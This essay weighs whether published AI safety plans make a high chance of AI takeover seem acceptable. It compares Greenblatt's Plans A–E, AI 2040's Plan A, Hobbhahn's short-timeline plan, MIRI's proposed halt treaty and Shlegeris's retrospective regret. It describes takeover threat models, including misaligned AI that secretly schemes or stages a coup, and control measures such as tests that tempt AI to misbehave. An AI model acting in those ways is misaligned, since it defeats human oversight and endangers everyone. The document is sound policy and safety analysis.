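# Whether harm-reduction AI safety plans make a high risk of AI takeover seem acceptable

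## The plans and the objection to them

Some researchers who believe that advanced AI could end human control of the future have nonetheless written plans for building it, though much more carefully than companies do now. They themselves estimate that several of these plans would leave a substantial chance of disaster even if everyone followed them. Others in the field want governments to stop the work altogether, and they object that such plans make a high chance of disaster look normal. Both groups think the danger is real, but they disagree about how to respond to it and how published plans affect readers.

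### Takeover, residual risk and a halt

AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. The worry arises because developers do not write a model's goals directly. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model performs well, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, points out that engineers cannot then edit those weights by hand to give the model a particular goal. A model may therefore pursue something its makers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, might be able to take control and keep it.

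Estimates of the danger vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI can outperform people at every task. They also cite Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Neither figure is for takeover alone, but they show why people in this debate often cite a number around 10%.

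Residual risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains after people carry out a plan. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the chance is 50% with no plan and 10% with one. The plan removes most of the danger, but the residual risk is still far above what a regulator would tolerate from an airline. Someone who writes a harm-reduction plan assumes that AI development will continue and tries to lower the risk, without claiming to bring it down to a level society would normally permit. The term comes from public health, where a clinic may hand out clean needles without approving of drug use. Acceptable risk is the level that society permits, so predicting a level of risk is different from calling it acceptable.

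A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most advanced models of the day), usually by international agreement. Its advocates include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and the campaign group PauseAI.

People who write harm-reduction plans expect AI companies to keep racing, though they mostly do not argue that this is wise. Even Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI and want a halt, concede that the political will for one does not yet exist. They describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem in which each fears that the others will continue if it stops. A researcher who expects the race to continue may still be able to change how a few companies develop AI.

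### Hobbhahn's plan for a company in a hurry

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *What's the short timeline plan?* in January 2025. He thought it plausible that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company, and it bothered him that nobody had published a detailed plan for that case. He wants to have the best possible advice ready if a company comes to him convinced that it will build such a system by 2027. He imagines that the company will follow his advice as long as doing so delays it by no more than three months.

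Most of Hobbhahn's assumptions follow from that customer. He supposes that nobody is willing to stop racing and that researchers make no major breakthrough in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He also assumes that one or a few American projects reach human-level AI first, with the government helping to protect it from theft. The developers keep the model away from the public and use it largely for safety research, perhaps doing a century of human work in less than a year, so that they can align or at least control its successor. At a minimum, the first AI that greatly speeds up this research must not be secretly scheming against the people who rely on it.

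A commenter on the post spelled out a further assumption, that governments will not react in time and so the job falls to the companies and to researchers who can influence them. The commenter found this reasonable but noted that a plan built on it leaves out work that might get the US government involved, or help it act sensibly once it is.

Hobbhahn does not estimate the probability of takeover under his plan. He says that his suggestions are not "anywhere near sufficient", and he likens the exercise to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before anyone has considered seatbelts or airbags. One reader complained that he treated every item on his list as the difference between survival and catastrophe. Hobbhahn replied that he meant only that, without these measures, the risk would clearly exceed what he thinks humanity should take. He put that threshold well below certain catastrophe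 but did not specify it.

### Greenblatt's ladder of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives numbers in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Greenblatt ranks five situations by how seriously the people in charge take misalignment risk, and asks what safety work each would allow.

| Plan | Who acts | What that buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
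| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled arrival of powerful AI |
| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time for safety work |
| C | A leading AI company | The two to nine months by which it leads its rivals |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly not interested | A limited share of the company's computing power |
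| E | Almost nobody | Very little, so the remaining task is to build political will |

He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. He attributes this roughly tenfold difference to how much time and effort people spend on safety.

The plans describe circumstances as much as choices. An engineer at an AI company cannot choose Plan A, because it needs governments. This helps explain why Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. He estimates a 7% chance of takeover even in his best case, with a decade of international cooperation, and a higher chance under Plans C and D. Even the best-case figure is close to the 10% that halt advocates call intolerable.

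### AI 2040 and its Plan A

The most demanding of the plans, Plan A, appeared in July 2026 in *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* tells a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and their decisive action delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt is one of the six authors, as is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that had earlier published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with a disastrous ending. In its announcement of *AI 2040*, the group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction, and as the least bad plan it knows of.

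Interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo sets out four principles:

- Buy time, by forbidding the runaway progress that could follow once AI systems do the AI research.
- Make research fully transparent, so that companies publish how they train their models.
- Spread the technology, so that other companies and countries can catch up with the leader.
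- Keep the build-up reversible. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody resumes the race with far more computing power than before.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but is not a listed author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that under the deal the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. The planners think the governments could find about 98.5% of the existing chips. All the chips go into licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors may audit, so neither country has to trust the other. The governments then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and set vast numbers of those AIs to work on alignment. If the problem is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

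The proposal requires far more of the world than the other plans do, except Greenblatt's own Plan A, which it resembles. Two rival powers must open their most valuable research to each other and agree in advance to the destruction of expensive infrastructure, whereas Hobbhahn's customer has to accept a three-month delay. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the government supports the population with a dividend. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the proposal as a call for a "verified slowdown" among the major world powers. According to 80,000 Hours, its authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

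The announcement gives no figure for residual risk, but in the summary published with the interview, 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts Plan A. 80,000 Hours compares this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", where one chamber in six is a risk of about 17%, and adds that every alternative is worse. Kokotajlo's figure is about twice the 7% that Greenblatt gives for a similar plan, also called Plan A. The co-authors may disagree about the risk, or "total catastrophe" may cover more than takeover, because Kokotajlo also worries about war and about a few people seizing power.

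*AI 2040* also sketches alternatives, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*: fight China by sabotaging rival projects (Plan B), use the leading company's head start to work on safety (Plan C), race to superintelligence (Plan D), or shut everything down (Plan S). In Plan S, governments freeze AI capabilities, but one reader quoted a passage from *AI 2040* in which chip factories keep expanding slowly under regulation.

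Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly because he does not expect a shutdown to last, and he thinks progress would resume at full speed once it broke down. He also worries that a secret project could overtake the rest of the world during a shutdown, and he does not want to forgo the benefits of human-level AI. Alexander similarly doubts that any agreement would hold for decades, and he cites arms control as a precedent. The last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. But Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable, and in an online discussion one of the scenario's authors at the AI Futures Project said Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

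Plan A is an awkward example of harm reduction. It fits the definition, since development continues and a large risk remains. But it also calls for a treaty and a pause lasting years, and many of the mechanisms it describes would work equally well for a halt.

### The halt that MIRI proposes

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher, compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI. Barnett and Scher favour first building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop development on demand, and then using it. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, middling under a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and high under either light regulation like today's or an American government project to race ahead. They give these ratings in words, not percentages. They conclude that every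 path except the halt appears to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues then drafted the treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The coalition would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models. To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

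The coalition would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. Their reason is that a cap on computing power alone would not stop AI capabilities from advancing. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year, so after four years at that pace, a training run at the legal limit would match one 81 times larger today.

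The halt would last until alignment research has a years-long record of solving its problems and experts agree that its methods work, which could take decades. The authors grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but say it might also fall short. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against countries that refuse to comply, and could go on to disrupt their projects. Because no government would sign this today, the authors propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement. They acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead and some danger of authoritarian abuse. They also do not promise that the agreement would hold, since a state might run a covert project.

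MIRI and the *AI 2040* team disagree about whether to stop before or after building AI that can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before. They doubt that such systems would be aligned or controllable enough to do useful safety work, and they call relying on them an irresponsible gamble. *AI 2040* proposes pausing once AI reaches that level, at about human-expert ability, so that these systems can help with alignment research. Kokotajlo thinks that a decade of research by humans alone would probably not be enough.

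Scher and colleagues write, "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They note that society, for instance in the nuclear industry, takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

### The objection

The objection to harm-reduction plans starts from that judgement, which is in MIRI's own words; the steps that follow are a reconstruction of the case against publishing such plans. Most policymakers, executives and voters haven't decided how much takeover risk is tolerable, and they look to worried experts for guidance. When those experts publish a plan that would leave a 10% or 15% chance of catastrophe, and present it as the sensible course, their audience learns that a responsible person can accept that much risk. Companies can then claim that a modest set of safeguards meets the experts' standard. Politicians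 who might have backed a halt see an easier option that respected people endorse, and those who still ask for a halt look extreme by comparison. On this view, a plan can do harm even if its technical advice is sound and nobody ever carries it out, because it weakens the most persuasive reason for stopping, which is that nobody would accept these odds from any other industry.

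## Predicting a risk, tolerating it and endorsing it

Halt advocates worry that people will take a figure like 10% or 15% as approval of that level of risk, but the figure alone doesn't show whether its author approves. Suppose a researcher estimates a 45% chance of AI takeover if a company carries on as it is, and a 20% chance if it adopts her plan (both numbers are invented). When she cites the 20%, she could mean any of four things.

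| Statement | What the researcher means | What would prove her wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | If the company follows the plan, a 20% chance of takeover will remain. | Better evidence about how such AI systems behave |
| Comparison | 20% is better than 45%. | Evidence that the plan doesn't lower the risk |
| Toleration | The company may run a 20% risk, because every available option is worse. | An available option with a lower risk |
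| Endorsement | 20% is low enough to proceed. | A good argument for a stricter limit |

Predicting a risk doesn't mean approving of it, just as forecasting a million deaths in a war doesn't mean recommending the war. Comparing two options shows which is better, but both may still be intolerable. Tolerating a risk involves a claim about all the options, so the researcher needs to have looked at all of them. Endorsing the 20% risk means judging it by a standard of acceptable risk, regardless of the alternatives.

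Toleration and endorsement are easy to confuse because both lead to the same advice today, which is to go ahead. The advice changes when somebody finds a safer option. Imagine that governments become willing to halt AI development, and that the researcher puts the risk under a halt at 5%. If she merely tolerated the 20%, she now has to tell the company to stop. If she endorsed it, she can let the company continue, since 20% is as low as it was before. Surgeons face the same distinction. An operation that kills one patient in five may be right for somebody with a 45% chance of dying without it, but no surgeon would offer it to a healthy person. (The patient can also refuse, whereas most people have no say in what an AI company does.)

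The available options depend on who is choosing. A president might be able to arrange a treaty with China, which an engineer can't do. So the researcher could truthfully tell the engineer that every other available option is worse than her plan, but that might be false if she said it to the president.

Kokotajlo and MIRI disagree roughly about whether to tolerate the risk. In the 80,000 Hours summary, the case for taking the 15% risk he estimates under Plan A is that every alternative is worse, which is almost entirely an argument for toleration. MIRI could accept the 15% estimate and still reject the plan, because it thinks a halt would be safer and that governments could eventually bring one about. Kokotajlo is open to switching to a shutdown, as one would expect of someone who tolerates a risk without endorsing it.

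### How a comparison becomes an approval

Suppose the researcher publishes her estimate that the plan would cut the chance of AI takeover from 45% to 20%. She has predicted the risk with and without the plan, but she has not said whether the company should go ahead. A journalist reports that a leading safety researcher has a plan to bring the risk down to 20%. A government adviser, with room for one line in a minister's briefing, writes that the experts' plan carries a 20% risk. The company then announces that it has adopted the plan in full. The minister, who has never heard of the 45% figure, concludes that the company meets the experts' standard and that 20% must therefore be low enough.

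No one had to lie for the minister to reach her conclusion. The 20% looked good only in comparison with the 45%, which the journalist left out, so the minister had a single number and a plan with an expert's name on it. Readers tend to infer an author's verdict when she doesn't state one, and the minister's inference is understandable. People who publish plans for a bridge usually want it built, and she would expect an expert who found a 20% chance of takeover intolerable to say so loudly.

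The example shows that the slide can happen, but not that it is common. Many people who hear about Plan A may never hear the 15% figure. Zvi predicted that most people who discuss the plan won't read it and will reduce it to about five points: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the world's computing power, threaten to destroy data centres if the deal collapses, and expect very fast change anyway. His list includes no risk figure, so if he is right, these people will learn that worried experts want to slow AI down, which halt advocates should mostly welcome, without learning that a 15% risk is acceptable. However, someone who hears about the plan without its residual risk might suppose that it makes AI safe, which seems to me a worse mistake than thinking 15% is tolerable.

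Anecdotal evidence also suggests that readers of Plan A struggled to separate its predictions from its recommendations. Richard Ngo, who had helped to critique the plan during its writing, complained that he found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism. Zvi reports that many people had the same trouble, and that Thomas Larsen, a co-author, responded by pointing to a supplement that sorts the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Hobbhahn described a related confusion. He first noticed how many unlikely things had to go right and took this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, when he could have concluded that the problem was hard and this was the best plan so far. These readers were confused about the events in the story, not about whether a 15% risk is acceptable. But they know the field well, and a minister with a one-line briefing would have less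 information to help separate predictions from recommendations.

### Buck Shlegeris's regret

The best first-hand account of a slipping standard comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt also works. In 2023 he gave a conference talk about how he would try to align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He imagined a company, Magma, about to build AI capable of transforming the world. If Magma doesn't use its AI, somebody else's may cause a catastrophe, but if Magma uses its AI as freely as it can, that AI may stage a coup. Shlegeris looked for a way to avoid both dangers, with better evaluation of the AI's work and tests that tempt it to misbehave.

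He told the audience he would mix what he thought developers would do with what he thought they should do, and hoped this wouldn't be confusing. Someone had already complained to him that the talk's title made his own proposal sound like the field's consensus.

When Shlegeris published the transcript, he added a note expressing one major regret, that he had been far too relaxed about the risk. He thought there was something like a 10–20% chance of AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within the next ten years. He now called it "totally unacceptable" for companies to impose such a risk on the world unilaterally, both by common sense and on the longtermist view, which gives great weight to future generations. The benefits of the technology might be enormous, but he didn't think getting them a decade sooner justified a massive risk.

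Shlegeris wrote that he had described the plan so calmly mostly because he had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of takeover is. His own estimate of the risk from AI used to be much higher, so 10–20% felt low to him. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people who were much more pessimistic than he was, and naturally ended up defending the view that a plan was more likely to work than they thought. He had got used to presenting 10–20% as an optimistic estimate, as it is to someone who expects near-certain disaster.

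His second reason was how he saw his job. He did technical research to help AI developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and he left it to others to keep the world out of such a bad situation in the first place. He took the same attitude in the talk, where he said he was trying to make one particular period of a year or two go well and that a problem outside that period was someone else's. As a result, he often wasn't thinking about the fact that the whole situation was unacceptable.

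I think this second reason applies more widely than the first. Hobbhahn did a similar job when he wrote for a company in a hurry. Anyone who advises a customer like that has to set aside the question of whether the customer should be doing this at all, and may forget to return to it. Hobbhahn did say his measures were nowhere near sufficient, so forgetting isn't inevitable.

Shlegeris noticed his error mainly by talking to Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies. Barnes wanted standards that a plan like his probably couldn't meet. She was comparing the plan with a fixed requirement, while he had been comparing it with his old estimates and his friends' gloomier ones.

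He then wrote the preface he wished he had given, which begins, "This is not the plan that humanity deserves." In it, he wrote that developers in Magma's position should almost always try hard to find an alternative to deploying a dangerous model with only these safeguards. He added that following the plan makes sense only for developers already in exceptionally dire circumstances, which would themselves reflect a massive failure of coordination by society. He still tolerated the risk in those narrow cases, but he ruled out endorsing it.

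Shlegeris had also become more hopeful that AI companies could be much more careful than he had assumed. He thought it plausible that people worried about takeover should try to coordinate to get the overall risk to about 1%, instead of just trying to get it to about 10%. Developers could go slower at the end, for instance by automating research over a decade instead of in a single year of explosive growth. They could also demand much stronger arguments that their systems were safe, based on an understanding of the models' inner workings or on theory that holds for more powerful systems, rather than on the coarse tests of behaviour his talk had relied on.

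He offered 1% as a target but didn't call it acceptable. If a takeover killed everyone, a 1% chance of one would mean about 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

Even so, Shlegeris thought his original plan was worth pursuing, because something even riskier was likely to happen otherwise. He wanted to put some effort into getting developers to follow a plan at least as good as his, rather than spend all of it on finding them a better one. Preferring the plan to the likely alternative is consistent with calling it unacceptable, just as a person can believe that nobody should drive home drunk and still want a drunk driver to wear a seatbelt.

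### What the regret is evidence for

Shlegeris's note is direct evidence from the AI field that an author's sense of acceptable risk can slip. Shlegeris, an expert, finds a 10–20% chance of takeover appalling on reflection, but for a while he had talked about it as if it were fairly good. Halt advocates are right that this happens to at least some people.

Their objection is that a published plan has this effect, but Shlegeris blames his surroundings, and in particular his habit of comparing 10–20% with higher numbers, including his own earlier ones. If he is right, very pessimistic forecasts can make a large risk feel small. This is awkward for halt advocates, many of whom give high estimates themselves, although Shlegeris doesn't say whether the people he argued with wanted a halt.

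Shlegeris reports that his estimate felt low next to his colleagues' higher numbers. His case also differs from anchoring, which pulls a person's estimate towards a number seen beforehand, because he describes a change in his attitude to his estimate and doesn't report that their numbers raised the estimate itself.

I wouldn't put much more weight on the case than that, because it is one man's explanation of his own state of mind after the event, and people often misjudge why they felt as they did. Someone who never noticed the same slip would not have written a note about it, so we can't infer from the case how common the slip is. We also don't know what the audience concluded. Most ministers and voters don't regularly argue with people who expect AI to take over, so they would rarely feel the pressure that Shlegeris describes.

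Two colleagues corrected him in conversation. One was Greenblatt, who later published plans with takeover risks of up to 75%. Someone can evidently work on such plans and still notice when a colleague has become too comfortable with them.

### Prefaces, ladders and floors

Authors have tried several ways to keep their predictions from sounding like endorsements. Shlegeris does this most explicitly, by saying in his preface that it is bad to need the plan. But the audience in the hall never heard the preface, and anyone can quote his 10–20% figure without it.

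An author can make this harder by putting the number and the verdict in one sentence. Our imaginary researcher might write: "This plan would leave a 20% chance of takeover, which no company has any right to impose, and I recommend it only to a company that would otherwise run a 45% risk." A journalist could still quote the 20% alone, but would have to cut the rest of the sentence. Experiments on warnings and disclosures are relevant to whether readers take any notice of such warnings.

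Better placement wouldn't fix the preface's other weakness, which is that it permits the plan in exceptionally dire circumstances but leaves the developer to decide whether its circumstances qualify. Every company in a race can say that its rivals will build the dangerous system if it doesn't. Shlegeris stipulates that Magma is in that position, but a real company might believe it is because the belief is convenient. His instruction to look hard for alternatives helps, but a company in a hurry may not search thoroughly.

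Greenblatt built the comparison into the names of his plans. Mentioning Plan C or Plan D implies that there is a Plan A, so a minister who hears that a company is following Plan D will at least suspect that somebody has thought of something better. The names preserve the comparison better than a preface does, because it is present whenever someone mentions a plan by name.

Ranking the plans does less to stop readers from seeing the top plan's risk as acceptable, because a ranking shows which plan is best but not whether it is good enough. In ordinary English, "Plan A" also means what you want to do. None of Greenblatt's five plans is a halt, so a reader who sees only his ranking could take Plan A's 7% risk as the lowest available. *AI 2040* does better by including a shutdown, Plan S, among its alternatives.

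Greenblatt's reaction to *AI 2040*, which Zvi quotes, shows how easily an author moves between endorsing a plan and ranking it above others. He said that Plan A seemed good, "or at least the best plan anyone's written up". A hurried reader will probably remember "good" rather than the comparison that follows.

The *AI 2040* team also uses both kinds of language. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of, which is a comparison, but also says the plan is what it thinks should happen and is "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending "what would actually be good" even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. This isn't dishonest, since people often recommend the least bad option and repeating the caveat in every sentence would be tiresome. But "good" is an odd word for a plan with a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and most people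 who hear the plan described that way won't hear about the risk.

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo gave him several reasons for publishing Plan A, and that the one he remembers most is that it is "supposed to be a floor". When a politician proposes to ban data centres, gut safety rules to compete with China, or retrain people who lose their jobs, Alexander wants readers to ask whether that politician has any vision of where it all ends up, and whether the vision is as good as Plan A. If it isn't, he wants them to consider demanding something better. Alexander is reporting Kokotajlo's reason second-hand, in a post he labels as his own opinion, so the other authors may see the plan differently.

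"Floor" could mean two things here. One is a standard that rival proposals should at least match, much as doctors might expect a new drug to work at least as well as the best existing one. In that sense it is only a comparison, and the best existing drug may still be dreadful. This reading also explains how Alexander can call Plan A a floor while describing its story as the "best-of-all-possible-worlds", because the plan is the best that the team could come up with.

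"Floor" could also mean a minimum standard, so that any plan that meets it is good enough. If Plan A is the floor and leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe, a voter who applies the standard strictly will reject a plan that leaves 25% but accept one that leaves 15%. She is then endorsing a 15% risk, even though Kokotajlo only meant to tolerate it. Of the three wordings, "floor" seems the easiest to misread this way.

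### Whether a floor becomes a target

For now it may hardly matter whether people treat Plan A as a floor or a target. AI companies operate well below it, with no treaty and no joint control of chips, so the next steps are much the same either way. Zvi also quotes Greenblatt as saying that the plan holds up reasonably well if governments carry it out only partly or badly, and that nearby proposals still seem good to him. Greenblatt would apparently welcome many measures that fall short of the floor if the alternative is the current situation.

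Whether people regard Plan A as a minimum or as the target matters once governments are willing to do something drastic. If the United States and China are ready to inspect each other's data centres, they might also be ready to halt. Someone who regards the plan as a minimum should then ask whether governments can do better and take a halt seriously, while someone who regards it as the target will think the job is done when governments sign. Since every further reduction in risk takes money, time or political capital, governments and companies will be tempted to stop at whatever level respected people have told them is enough.

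Readers have some reason not to treat Plan A as final. According to Astral Codex Ten, its authors asked Alexander to stress that the plan is provisional and that they would recommend going slower or faster if their calculations changed. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut AI development down. However, Soares knows the debate well and was never likely to treat the plan as final.

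Shlegeris's note suggests a simple safeguard, which is to publish a target level of risk alongside the minimum standard. He wanted developers to follow a plan at least as good as his, with its 10–20% risk, and he also wanted people to aim for about 1%. A reader who sees both figures can't easily mistake the minimum standard for the target, which is at least ten times lower. Alexander's account of the minimum standard doesn't include a target.

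This matters more because of how the AI Futures Project hopes people will use Plan A. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and follows whichever plausible plan is ready, and says the group released Plan A in that spirit. If that works, officials will pick it up during a crisis, when they need something to carry out within the month. They will probably treat it as a target, even if the group calls it something else.

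## The argument, premise by premise

If officials treat a plan like Plan A as a target, publishing it might still be a good idea, because a world that hit the target would be much safer than one that carried on as it is. To show that the authors did harm by publishing, halt advocates need four premises:

1. Readers take a plan's residual risk as the level of risk its authors consider acceptable.
2. Policymakers and companies adopt that level as their own standard.
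3. Their doing so makes a halt less likely.
4. The lost chance of a halt does more harm than the plan does good.

The first three premises are matters of degree. Only some readers will misread a plan, and only some of the officials who do will act on the misreading. Together, these premises determine how much publishing a plan reduces the chance of a halt. The fourth compares that loss with the plan's benefit.

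No halt advocate appears to have published the whole argument, so the four premises are a reconstruction. When Plan A came out, Zvi listed ten leading criticisms of it. One was that the plan wouldn't work and the world needs a full pause, but none was that the plan would make a 15% risk seem acceptable. Two earlier essays by halt advocates contain large parts of the argument, though neither is about plans that state a residual risk.

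### Two essays against timid messages

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, published their argument in 2023, shortly after Anthropic published its first safety framework. When they discussed a moratorium with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, they repeatedly heard that stopping would be great but isn't feasible, so it makes sense to ask for something that is, and to avoid sounding so extreme that nobody listens. Leahy and Alfour call this lying if it predictably leaves others with false beliefs, even if the speaker never states a falsehood. A popular reply on the forum where they posted was that most people would call it misleading, but not a lie.

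Their main example is safety frameworks. They say that many researchers supported the frameworks much more loudly than they stated their private belief that a saner world would stop. As a result, people kept telling the two men that most of the field disagreed with them and that there was "an acceptable way to continue scaling" (training ever larger models). If such a way exists, it is easier than stopping, so nobody needs to stop. They add that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's framework to cast a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that companies racing to build advanced AI used this framing against them.

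Leahy and Alfour describe something close to the first three premises, drawing on their own meetings. They were campaigning for a halt and may have blamed the frameworks for refusals they would have heard anyway, but their account is firsthand.

Their remedy, though, fits the reconstructed argument badly. They want leading AI safety organisations to announce in a press release that a sane world would stop all progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people in every area), and that otherwise there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. They evidently expect people to find that 10% alarming. Someone who published a plan with a 10% residual risk and also said that a sane world would stop would be doing much of what they ask. They would probably still object if that person campaigned only for the plan.

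They also assert something like the fourth premise. They believe honest, coordinated opposition to the race would delay AGI much longer than any safety framework could, but they don't estimate how much longer or how likely the opposition is to succeed.

Nate Soares wrote MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) mainly for people who work in AI policy. One of his examples is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While his friends were drafting it, he advised them to be much more explicit that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this would take strong, enforceable regulations. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have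 survived.

Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that national politicians talked about AI regulation as a gift to China or to the big technology companies, as if AI were any other young industry. He thinks they never understood that the danger was extinction, and that a bill asking for annual reports gave them no reason to, because people who thought everyone might die would ask for more than paperwork. He concludes that timid messages are useless at best, because they distract from the real problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners sense that something is wrong.

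Soares worries that a politician who hears a small request will infer that the danger is small. In the first premise, the politician instead believes that the danger is 15% and infers that this level is tolerable. Either inference would hurt the case for a halt, but stating a plan's residual risk protects readers against the mistake Soares describes.

He admits that the failure of SB 1047 doesn't settle the disagreement, since he and his friend each read it as support for what they already thought. His better evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements, but pointed out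 that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. Most elected officials declined to comment publicly. The episode suggests that bluntness is less risky than policy staff fear, but it can't show that moderate proposals do damage, because nobody compared the two approaches.

Soares's test is whether a speaker has plainly conveyed how dire she thinks the situation is. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he gave examples of statements that pass. In one, an imaginary AI developer says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and every AI company should ideally shut down, but that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares finds the developer's action perhaps a bit cowardly but his statement courageous. Kokotajlo does well by this test. According to Zvi, Soares called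 Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen spelled out.

Both essays argue that people who would prefer a halt should say so. A researcher can do that on the first page of her harm-reduction plan, and neither essay argues that she should keep the plan to herself.

### Whether a stated risk sounds like approval

The obvious difficulty for the first premise is that an admission of high residual risk is frightening. A passenger who hears the pilot announce a one-in-seven chance of a crash will get off the plane, not conclude that the airline has a relaxed but respectable safety standard. Readers who learn that the people recommending Plan A expect a 15% chance of catastrophe might react the same way, especially when 80,000 Hours compares it to Russian roulette. On this view, the 15% figure is the best argument for a halt in the document, and leaving it out would make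 the plan more reassuring but less honest.

Some authors go further and warn readers explicitly. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, another plan for the imaginary company Magma, describes itself as "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world". That description is hard to read as a claim that the remaining danger is acceptable.

Halt advocates can reply that the passenger's reaction depends on what the pilot does next. Suppose the pilot says that the flight has a one-in-seven chance of crashing, that every other flight is worse, and that he is therefore about to take off. Some passengers will stay in their seats because he seems to know what he is doing and is on the plane too. A plan also combines a risk with a recommendation, and readers may give more weight to the recommendation.

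The warning can also fail because the number doesn't sound large. One commenter under Soares's essay observed that people are regularly urged to worry about unlikely events because the consequences would be huge, and that they learn to ignore these appeals. A 10% chance of takeover is far too high to count as that kind of unlikely event, but someone who hears it as a 90% chance that everything will be fine may still dismiss it as one.

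Both reactions could be common, even in the same person. A minister might come away from Plan A more worried about AI than before and also more willing to let it proceed at a 15% risk. If she had previously thought that the risk was about zero, she would now be more open to drastic measures than she was, despite her looser standard. If she had already been considering a halt, the looser standard might be the only thing the plan changed. The first premise is therefore most dangerous to a halt among people who already take AI risk seriously, who are also the people most likely to read the fine print. (Whether a stated probability shifts readers' own estimates is a question for experiments on anchoring.)

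### Whether anyone adopts the standard

The lack of an official standard so far helps halt advocates defend the second premise. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) define a risk threshold as the level of risk that a society or individual is willing to withstand. They argue that the first risk analyses of nuclear systems, during the Cold War, established thresholds that regulators and militaries still use to judge dangerous technology. No global body has agreed on a tolerable level for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, want the public to deliberate about how much harm to permit and aren't arguing for a halt. But their history suggests that early numbers can last, and if nobody else has proposed a figure, officials may start from the 10% or 15% in a well-known plan.

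One objection is that AI companies hardly need researchers' approval to take high risks. Anthropic continues to build frontier models despite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe. Companies tolerate such risks because they fear their rivals and want the revenue, and they would do so even if nobody had written a harm-reduction plan. The plans also require more than companies currently do. Plan A, for example, requires a treaty that does not exist, so no company could credibly claim to meet its standard today.

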